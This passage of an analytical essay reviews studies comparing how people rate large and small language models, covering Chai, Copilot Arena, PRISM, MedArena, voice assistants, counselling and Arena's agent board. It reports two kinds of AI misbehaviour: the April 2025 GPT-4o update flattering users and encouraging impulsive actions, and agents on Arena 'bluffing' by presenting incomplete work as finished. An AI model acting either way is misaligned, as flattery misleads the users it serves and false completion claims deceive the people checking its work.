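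The researchers randomly assigned new users to the blend, one of the three small models, or GPT-3.5, and followed them for 30 days. The main text gives at least 10,000 users per group, although a figure caption gives 5,000. Retention on day k was the share of a group that used the app that day. Engagement was the share of the group active around a given moment, so it rises when people stay longer or when more of them come back.

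To summarize a month of data, Lu and colleagues compared each group with the users of Pygmalion, one of the 6-billion-parameter models, and fitted a line:

log(group's rate / Pygmalion group's rate) = a + b × log(day)

Here a measures the early lead over Pygmalion, and b shows how fast that lead grows.

| System | Parameters | Engagement, a | Engagement, b | Retention, b | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
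| Pygmalion | 6 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Chai's own model | 6 billion | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Blend of all three | 25 billion in total | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 29.2 |

The blend of small models beat GPT-3.5 on both engagement and retention with about a twentieth of the computation. But GPT-3.5 had higher engagement than each small model on its own, so size still helped when a single model wrote all the replies. The researchers attribute the blend's advantage to variety, since each model contributed something different to the conversation.

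The table is reliable only as a rough ranking. Taken literally, its values would put the blend's engagement on day 20 at about 3,000 times Pygmalion's, so they must be on a scale that the paper doesn't explain. If the researchers multiplied the values by ten, the blend's engagement would be 2.2 times Pygmalion's and GPT-3.5's would be 1.6 times Pygmalion's, which is at least plausible.

The best system by retention could also depend on when the test ended. Vicuna's users were less likely than the blend's to return at first (the fitted value of a for retention was −0.4, compared with 0.2 for the blend), but Vicuna lost users more slowly. Lu and colleagues estimate that it would need about a year to catch up, but their fitted values imply five days with natural logarithms, or about a month with base-10 ones.

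The comparison also has the same main problem as the InstructGPT result. The small models were adapted to this kind of chat, while the large one was probably a general assistant. Chai had fine-tuned the small models on conversations and used a reward model to choose among their candidate replies. The paper describes no such preparation for GPT-3.5, which the researchers could access only through OpenAI's API.

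A more basic objection is that time spent on a companion app does not measure quality. People use Chai for entertainment, so a long visit may well mean that they enjoyed it, but it may also mean that they find it hard to stop. For an assistant, longer use can be a sign of worse help, because a person who gets a correct answer to a tax question in one message leaves sooner than one who has to ask five times. The Chai result is good evidence that small models can keep people talking, but it is almost no evidence of whether they give accurate help.

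### Votes inside a code editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from programmers at work. Its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code showed suggestions from two models, one above the other, as a person typed. Programmers voted by inserting a suggestion into their own code, pressing Tab for the top one or Shift+Tab for the bottom one. If they wanted neither, they kept typing.

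Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions in that time, or nearly 400 for every vote.

The resulting ranking had little in common with the benchmark rankings. Its rank correlations with three coding benchmarks were 0.10, −0.15 and −0.10, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Its correlations with Arena's rankings were higher, at 0.48 for the general ranking and 0.62 for the coding ranking. But with only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so even the 0.62 could be due to chance.

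Chi and colleagues noticed that small models tended to do better on benchmarks than in the editor. GPT-4o mini and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-Coder came last in the programmers' votes. But Codestral, Mistral's 22-billion-parameter coding model, came third, ahead of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Three developers had both a larger and a smaller general-purpose model in the test, which allows a more direct comparison by size. The table shows the difference between each pair's Bradley-Terry scores, converted to Elo points.

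| Larger model | Smaller model | Larger model's lead | Larger model's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 5 points | 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | −2 points | 50% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 16 points | 52% |

Only GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini is clearly more than noise. Programmers hardly distinguished between Meta's two models, although one is almost six times as large as the other.

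The method understated all the gaps between models because people chose the top suggestion 86% of the time. The order was random, so this favored no model, but position decided many votes. The best and worst of the ten models were 38 rating points apart. If everyone favored the top position equally strongly, the gap without that bias would have been about 80 points. Even then, the best model would be expected to beat the worst only about 61% of the time.

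The kind of work affected the votes more than the programming language did. When Chi and colleagues compared votes on websites and server software with votes on algorithm problems, the win rate differed by more than 16.6 percentage points for 31% of the pairs of models. When they compared Python with other programming languages, it differed by that much for only 7%. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since an average pair had around 260 votes and algorithm problems made up only 18% of the data. But algorithm problems are common in coding benchmarks, so a model could easily score well on those benchmarks without being as good at most of the work these programmers did.

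Qwen-2.5-Coder did worse on website and server code, on long files and in languages other than Python. Chi and colleagues suspect that too much training on benchmark-like problems hurts small models most. But even the 405-billion-parameter Llama did noticeably worse on website and server code.

### What speed is worth

The longer programmers waited for a pair of suggestions, the less likely they were to accept either one. The researchers therefore paired fast models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

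Speed could hardly affect which model won, because the extension waited for the slower model and then showed both suggestions together. This was sensible for comparing code quality, but it removed one of a small model's main advantages. In an ordinary editor, which shows one suggestion at a time, a small model could get more of its suggestions accepted by showing them before the programmer had typed too far for them to be useful.

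Chi and colleagues also adjusted the scores for each model's speed and the length of its suggestions, much as Arena does for style. Longer suggestions won more often. Slower models may have won slightly less often, but the estimate was barely distinguishable from zero. The adjustment changed the rankings of some models in the middle of the table but not the groups at the top and bottom.

The median programmer took seven seconds to decide whether to accept a suggestion, so acceptance doesn't mean the code was good. The researchers propose measuring how much of the accepted code is still there later, which would depend less on a good first impression.

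### The GPT-4o update that testers liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had changed the later stages of training, so model size presumably did not cause this behavior.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release. Results from fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares them with everyone else. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

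OpenAI's expert testers talk to each new model before release, and a few said that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery, which no one explicitly flagged. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company chose to rely on users' approval over the testers' impressions.

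OpenAI changed its mind after watching the full release for two days. Late on Sunday, 27 April, it altered the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's explanation became more specific between its first and second posts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second identified a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

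The training and the test both used the same kind of approval, so the test was a poor check on flattery. Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. If a model pleases a thousand people and encourages one to do something reckless, its approval rate hardly changes.

OpenAI published neither the length nor the results of its A/B test, so it isn't clear that a longer test would have helped. The problem became obvious within days of the full release, which suggests that the test measured the wrong things or included too few people.

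OpenAI promised to let behavior problems, such as flattery or made-up facts, block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for flattery to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback and give people more control over the model's personality.

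### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Earlier that month, Meta had released Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses 17 billion at a time. In its announcement, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta reported a score of 1,417 on Arena for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, but the version people could download was a different one.

Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder doesn't give the released version's score and notes that the differences between models were often marginal, so the 30-place drop may reflect only a small difference in score. But anyone who chose Maverick because it ranked second got a different model from the one with that ranking.

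Arena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version, whose answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version for human preference, and that Arena had changed its rules. Meta had also tested many other variants in private, so luck may have raised the score slightly.

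Arena's correction for style accounted for only a small part of the difference between the experimental and released versions. With style control, which corrects for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth place, whereas replacing it with the released version led to a drop of thirty places. Its score also fell from 1,417 to 1,307 points with style control, but the ranks are more informative because the correction shifts the whole scale. Voters must have been responding to other things that Meta had changed, such as the emoji or the general tone.

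Meta offered both versions under the same name, and nothing suggests that they differed in size. Tuning alone can evidently determine whether voters rank a model near the top or well below it.

Some benchmark scores were also too low because of how answers were marked. Artificial Analysis at first counted answers such as "The best answer is A" as wrong on its multiple-choice tests. When it began to accept this wording, Maverick's index rose from 49 to 50, and that of Scout, a smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43.

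### How Arena scores agent sessions

Arena opened its agent board in June 2026. People there work with one model, the agent, rather than comparing two answers. They give it a job that it can do with tools such as web search or a command line, and sometimes work with it over hundreds of turns. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks, including about 28,000 requests to write code and 17,000 to look something up.

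Arena picks the model for each session at random and doesn't tell the user which one it is. Because of this, the people who get one model should be much like those who get another, and a difference in results is probably due to the model. For each signal of success, the score is

net improvement = model's average result − average result of all models

For example, if users confirmed 60% of tasks as done with one model, compared with 52% on average, that model's net improvement on that signal would be 8 points. Recent sessions count more than old ones.

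As Arena explained in November 2026, the overall score gives equal weight to four signals.

- **Task completion:** how often users explicitly confirm that a task is done.
- **Praise and complaint:** whether a user's messages during a task contain more praise than complaints.
- **Steerability:** how well the model responds when a user corrects it.
- **Bash reliability:** how rarely the model's own mistakes make a command fail.

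Task completion is a closer measure of usefulness than a vote on style, but it still depends on what users notice. Arena found that agents occasionally present incomplete work as finished, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't check may well confirm that such a task is complete, much as the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study accepted faulty code that passed a few simple tests. Since October 2026 Arena has counted false claims of completion in a separate Alignment Index, so they don't directly lower a model's main score.

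The other signals have weaknesses too. A flattering model may earn more praise, as GPT-4o did. Failed commands count as much as unfinished tasks, although a user may never see the failed commands.

Arena corrected two of its signals in the fall of 2026, which changed many models' scores. Steerability had measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made many mistakes had many chances to do well, while one that got things right the first time earned no credit. The signal for commands had also covered only sessions where something had gone wrong.

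Arena also sells this kind of information to AI companies, as detailed results from its users. By June 2026 the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. These results give developers better evidence about use than a public ranking can. However, Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks, and those companies can learn a great deal about what its particular users like.

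### Expensive and cheap models on real tasks

Copilot Arena is a published live test from 2025 that compares models of known sizes from the same family. Arena's agent board allows a rougher comparison of 2026 models. Arena doesn't list their sizes, but it publishes the median cost of a task, and several developers have both expensive and cheap models on the board. The scores below come from the 13 August board (Arena, 2026) and a later Arena list from the fall.

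| Date | Model and reasoning setting | Net improvement | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Claude Fable 5, High | +12.0% | $2.18 |
| August | Claude Opus 5, High | +12.2% | $1.78 |
| August | Claude Sonnet 5, High | +7.1% | $0.92 |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol, xHigh | +10.9% | $1.38 |
| August | GPT-5.6 Luna, xHigh | +4.3% | $0.04 |
| Fall | MiMo-V2.6 Pro | +3.7% | $0.12 |
| Fall | MiMo-V2.6 Flash | +2.5% | $0.06 |
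| Fall | GPT-6 Luna, Max | +2.9% | $0.08 |
| Fall | GPT-6 Luna, Low | −4.8% | $0.01 |

*Scores from different dates are not comparable, because both the scoring and the average model changed.*

Within a family, the cheaper model usually scored lower. In August, OpenAI's Luna trailed Sol by 6.6 points at the same reasoning setting, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 trailed Opus 5 by 5 points. If price is a fair guide to size, larger models have an advantage on long tasks. The exception is Fable 5, which cost more than Opus 5 but scored no higher. Opus 5 appeared on the leaderboard seven weeks after Fable 5, so newer training methods may have made up for a smaller size.

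The amount of reasoning mattered about as much as the choice of model. GPT-6 Luna gained 7.7 points between its "Low" and "Max" reasoning settings. But Opus 5 scored slightly lower at "Max" than at "High", even though "Max" cost almost twice as much.

Cost per task is also an imperfect proxy for model size. Arena found that some models with low list prices are expensive in practice because they take more steps or people need more turns to get what they want. A small model that needs repeated correction can lose much of its price advantage.

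The cheaper model can even score higher when models are ranked on task completion alone. In Arena's ranking by that signal from late 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 1,346 points, Fable 5.2 has 1,338 and Opus 5.5 has 1,334, all at the "Max" setting. The gaps are small and may be noise. Perhaps all three models finish most of the jobs that people bring to Arena, in which case task completion would barely distinguish them.

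## Do the findings hold for other people, tasks and languages?

The findings hold only in part. Rankings shift by a few places depending on whom researchers ask, and small models with suitable tuning have matched or beaten larger ones at some specialized tasks. But when two models have similar tuning and people need help to get something right, the larger one usually wins clearly. Evidence on languages other than English is limited.

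### People from more countries and age groups

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries. In late 2023 they held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants talked about their values in some conversations, controversial subjects in others, and anything they liked in the rest. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers instructed the models to stay under about 50 words, which removed most of the advantage of longer answers.

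Under these conditions, Zephyr, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, did significantly better than in Arena votes, and OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse. Zephyr did best on controversial subjects and ranked much lower when people could talk about anything. Participants gave low scores to refusals and somewhat low scores to phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", so a small model that engages with a touchy question can beat a large one that declines. However, refusals, formatting and similar features together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

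Rankings also differed by region. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral's model of the same size rose seven places in Africa. Some of this is probably chance. The British and American samples included at least 600 of the 1,500 participants, which left at most 900 for the rest of the world. Kirk and colleagues found that random groups of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings.

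In the American sample, even the most popular model was a participant's favorite less than half the time. When it appeared with three others, it had a 45% chance of being the favorite, well above the 25% expected by chance.

A much larger study found that model rankings varied more with age than with ethnicity or politics. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, the research recruitment company they work for. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. The researchers weighted the results to match census data. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank among 28 models by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

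The rankings shifted more with age than with the other two traits, and this difference is probably real. Each demographic group supplied a similar number of comparisons, so chance should have moved the rankings about equally for all three traits. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth. But many of the lower-ranked models had nearly the same score, so a small difference in preferences may be enough to move a model a few places.

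Age made less difference in *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compared models on marketing ideas. Its ratings were broadly consistent across ages 25 to 64. The youngest and oldest groups differed more, but each supplied fewer than 200 evaluations. Perhaps people of different ages agree more about what makes a good marketing idea than about what makes a good conversation.

### One person's ranking

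Rankings should differ more between individuals than between groups, which differ by a few places. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the ranking from all users was 0.43 with the Elo method and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry method. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people and misleads some of them.

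That conclusion is too strong for the amount of data. The average user sent 59 requests, and there were 20 models, so each model took part in about six contests per user. A win rate from six contests has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, or roughly 140 Elo points.

Suppose that everyone had identical tastes and that the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 120 points. The expected correlation would then be about

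120 / √(120² + 140²) = 0.65

So even if users agreed completely, the correlation would be far below 1. The observed 0.43 is lower still, which fits the differences in taste that Fradkin and colleagues estimated from many more votes. The 0.04 is harder to believe, because both methods used the same votes. A Bradley-Terry fit becomes unstable when a model has won or lost all of its few contests, which must often happen with so little data.

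Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each user's scores from the topics and writing style of that user's requests. Their predictions had 35% less error for Elo scores and 12% less for Bradley-Terry scores than giving every user the average. But they tested the predictions on only 18 users and chose their prediction model's design by its results on those same users, so the improvement would probably be smaller for new people.

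### Specialists and ordinary raters

Crowd workers and experts can disagree sharply about individual answers. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares their ratings of the same summaries on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement was 0.02 on coherence and 0.06 on relevance, and it was below chance on consistency (−0.35) and fluency (−0.39). The crowd workers also failed to distinguish between these four qualities, much as the workers in Hosking and colleagues' study let a general impression affect their marks for specific faults.

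Consistently lower marks from one group also count as disagreement on this kind of measure, which may explain some of the negative values. The groups may also still agree about which model is better on average, even if they disagree about single summaries. Still, values near zero give little reason to trust untrained raters on these qualities.

Comparing specialists with ordinary raters fairly requires asking both groups the same questions, which researchers don't always do. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the same 90 answers that ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to medical questions from Reddit. Physicians scored qualities such as accuracy, completeness and possible harm, while laypeople scored how trustworthy, understandable and practical an answer seemed. Any disagreement between the groups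 could therefore come from the different rating questions as well as from differences in medical knowledge.

Expert raters don't necessarily favor large models. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Arena in which clinicians asked their own medical questions. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 992 points and its more expensive o1 scored 981. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 989, and an older one with 90 billion scored 952. Each score had a margin of error of around 50 points, so the clinicians showed no clear preference within either pair.

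Clinicians also cared about more than accuracy. Only 153 votes came with a reason, and about a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, while about a fifth concerned accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that correcting for style left the ranking almost unchanged but did change the gaps between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrank from 257 points to 161, so style accounted for more than a third of it. The clinicians took a median of 55 seconds to vote, and the researchers warn that a persuasive wrong answer could still win.

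Judge models can't reliably replace specialists either. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), judge models generally agreed with specialists on the best system but not on the order of the others. The average correlation with the specialists' rankings was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. Combining several judges lowered it to −0.07. The judges also overestimated how often the better system won.

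Demanding work can produce much larger gaps between models than ordinary chat does. *DSArena* (2026) collected 2,038 votes on data analysis reports. Claude Opus 5 won 88.5% of its comparisons and finished 133 points ahead of second-placed GPT-5.6 Sol. If these points are on the same scale as Arena's, that lead is nearly four times the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text board in November 2026. The high win rate partly depends on how weak the other models were. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came third, so the ranking doesn't simply follow product tier.

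### Working with a model instead of judging its answers

Most raters read answers and choose between them, but people who use an assistant also rephrase their questions, check the replies and decide when to give up. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, measured what happens when crowd workers do a task with a model's help. They compared four models that differed in size and tuning. TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage were OpenAI models tuned to follow instructions. Davinci (the original GPT-3) and AI21 Labs' Jumbo were large models without such tuning.

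| Task and measure | TextDavinci (large, tuned) | TextBabbage (small, tuned) | Davinci (large, untuned) | Jumbo (large, untuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: replies that made sense | 94% | 84% | 89% | 86% |
| Chat: replies specific to the user's message | 83% | 81% | 92% | 84% |
| Chat: replies that did not put the user off | 91% | 88% | 91% | 87% |
| Chat: would talk to it again (1 to 5) | 4.09 | 3.35 | 3.80 | 3.21 |
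| Quiz: correct answers | 69% | 52% | 48% | 54% |
| Quiz: helpfulness (1 to 5) | 4.60 | 3.84 | 3.52 | 3.26 |
| Crossword: correct letters | 63% | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Crossword: helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.14 | 2.27 | 1.92 | 2.20 |

In casual chat, users rated TextDavinci best on most qualities, but they were just as inclined to keep talking to Davinci. Lee and colleagues think this is because Davinci's replies were more specific. When a user mentioned having a cat, TextDavinci asked for its name five times out of five, while Davinci's replies varied, though one made no sense. Users gave TextDavinci a higher score for whether they would talk to the model again, but the difference from Davinci was small enough to be chance.

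Users rated TextBabbage, a small tuned model, more highly than its results justified on both the quiz and the crossword. Quiz takers found it more helpful than the untuned models Davinci and Jumbo, although they answered about as many questions correctly with any of the three. Crossword solvers rated it at least as helpful as those two models, but they filled in the fewest correct letters with it. Its answers were clear and confidently worded but often wrong. For example, one user got an answer naming the United States as the winner of the 2018 World Cup.

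TextBabbage lost its advantage over Davinci in chat, where Davinci made sense more often and gave more specific replies. In chat, the software gave every model a few example conversations before the user's message, but in the quiz and the crossword it gave the model only what the user had typed. The examples probably helped the untuned models most, as OpenAI's few-shot prompt had helped GPT-3.

The large tuned model, TextDavinci, beat the small tuned one, TextBabbage, on every measure in the table. People's quiz accuracy was 17 percentage points higher with TextDavinci, and they used 1.8 queries per question compared with 2.6. This is good evidence that size still matters when the tuning is similar and the task has a right answer.

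Users can make up for some of a small model's weaknesses. On nutrition questions, TextBabbage had the lowest score when it answered alone, but people who used it tied for the highest. There were only six questions per subject, so the result may be luck. But TextBabbage's users learned to work around its limits, for instance by including the possible answers in their questions.

### Voice assistants

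People want different things from spoken answers than from written ones. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) had native English speakers in the United States talk to one of seven voice assistants for ten minutes. Some chatted freely, while others had a goal or asked the assistant to do things like book a flight. The researchers collected 776 ratings of overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 6.

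| System | Satisfaction | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 4.98 | 0.575 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.66 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4o mini with separate speech software | 4.51 | 0.498 |
| Qwen3-Omni, 30 billion | 4.21 | 0.575 |
| Voxtral Small, 24 billion | 3.98 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 3.69 | 0.466 |
| Ultravox, 8 billion | 3.34 | 0.384 |

Satisfaction correlated at 0.85 with the average score on 40 benchmark tasks. With seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be weak or nearly perfect. Gan and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.98 by weighting some benchmark questions more heavily than others. However, they had fitted the weights using most of the same ratings they tested them on, which they acknowledge inflates the result.

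The two audio versions of GPT-4o give the clearest comparison by size, assuming that "mini" means smaller. The full version scored 1.3 points higher on satisfaction, far more than chance would explain. But the text version of GPT-4o mini, with one program to transcribe the user's speech and another to read out the answers, scored 0.8 points higher than the audio version of mini. This closed almost two-thirds of the gap without a larger chat model, although the speech programs have parameters of their own, so the whole system was larger than the chat model's name suggests.

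Users also rated that system 0.3 points higher than Qwen3-Omni, which had a higher benchmark score, but the rating difference could be due to chance. Dissatisfied users most often complained about robotic speech, mentioning it in 43% of their comments and wordiness in another 17%. Long answers often help a model win votes in text, but listeners can't skim them.

### Counselling

The strongest recent claim that model size doesn't decide preferences comes from mental health. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) had 20 models of many sizes reply to messages from people seeking counselling. Both preferred and rejected replies came from models of widely varying size, so the researchers concluded that size was "not a decisive factor".

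These preferences came from GPT-4o rather than people. It scored every reply on seven principles, including empathy, clarity and support for the client's autonomy. Two psychotherapists then judged 200 of the resulting pairs. One agreed with GPT-4o's choice in 92% of cases and the other in 85%. This agreement is high, but the pairs were fairly easy to judge because the researchers had left out replies with similar scores.

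They then trained two Llama models on these preferences and had GPT-4o compare the models' replies with its own.

| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Before, similar length | After, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 28.5% | 69.4% | 15.0% | 46.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 29.3% | 87.0% | 18.5% | 77.0% |

*"Similar length" means that the model had to write about as much as GPT-4o.*

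The two therapists also clearly preferred the trained 8-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o, so the result doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4o's judgment. But the comparison has the same limitation as the InstructGPT one, because the small model was trained specifically for the task, while GPT-4o had only a short instruction to act as a psychotherapist.

The larger of the two Llama models gained more from the same kind of tuning, whereas Gao and colleagues and Hou and colleagues had found that larger models gained less. Before training, the larger Llama led the smaller one by only 7 Elo points, or 44 when the replies were of similar length. After training, it led by 188 points, or 235 when the replies were of similar length. Each Llama learned from a reward model of its own size, but both reward models picked GPT-4o's preferred reply about 98% of the time, so this probably doesn't explain why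 the larger Llama gained more.

In another study of this field, *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), ordinary users and therapists both rated models' answers above answers written by therapists. Both groups also liked some open models at least as much as proprietary ones. These were ratings of written answers, and neither study followed clients to see whether the advice helped.

### Languages other than English

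PRISM covered many countries, but everyone wrote in English. The counselling, voice and age-group studies were in English too, as was nearly all of InstructGPT's data. None of these studies can show whether small models are rated further below large ones in other languages than in English.

Model size may matter more in languages other than English. Base training usually includes far less text in most of these languages, and larger models are better at retaining uncommon facts, so they may also retain more of a language that is rare in their training data. The one relevant benchmark result suggests otherwise. In the 2023 study that fine-tuned LLaMA models on 12 public datasets, the best data closed 58% of the gap between the models with 13 and 30 billion parameters on questions in 11 languages, about as much as on the programming test. But these were short questions with known answers, and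 a model can get them right while writing awkwardly in the user's language.

The developer may matter as much as size. Zhang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o more often rejected English counselling replies from models made in countries where English is not the main language. They suggest those developers may concentrate on their own languages. If so, some models that rank low in English could do well in those languages.

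Arena's votes could help answer this question, since a large share of its requests are in languages other than English. A fair test would compare the gap between a small and a large model in English with the gap between the same models in another language, which requires four scores. If each score rests on 1,000 decisive votes and has a margin of error of about 22 points, the comparison has a margin of about 44 points. The small model could fall 30 points further behind in Hindi than in English, and the difference would still be within the margin of error.

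### When a small model can be expected to keep up

For conversations in English, the results suggest several conditions that help a small, well-tuned model match a larger one in ratings.

- Its tuning fits the task better than the larger model's does. This was true of the counselling model that beat GPT-4o, and of TextBabbage against the untuned models in the quiz.
- The requests are within its abilities. In Petrova and colleagues' study, a judge model decided that 93% of conversations had achieved their purpose, which leaves little room for a more capable model to stand out. Data analysis reports separated models much more.
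- Raters can't easily check the answers. Crossword solvers found TextBabbage helpful even though they made more mistakes with it. In such cases the small model matches the larger one's ratings without being as useful.
- The larger model has a habit that people dislike. Refusals lowered scores in PRISM, where Zephyr did well on controversial subjects.
- The rest of the product is good. Separate speech software made GPT-4o mini a much better voice assistant.

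Better-fitting tuning is probably the most important of these. When the larger model was tuned similarly to the smaller one, as with TextDavinci and the larger Llama, it still did much better.
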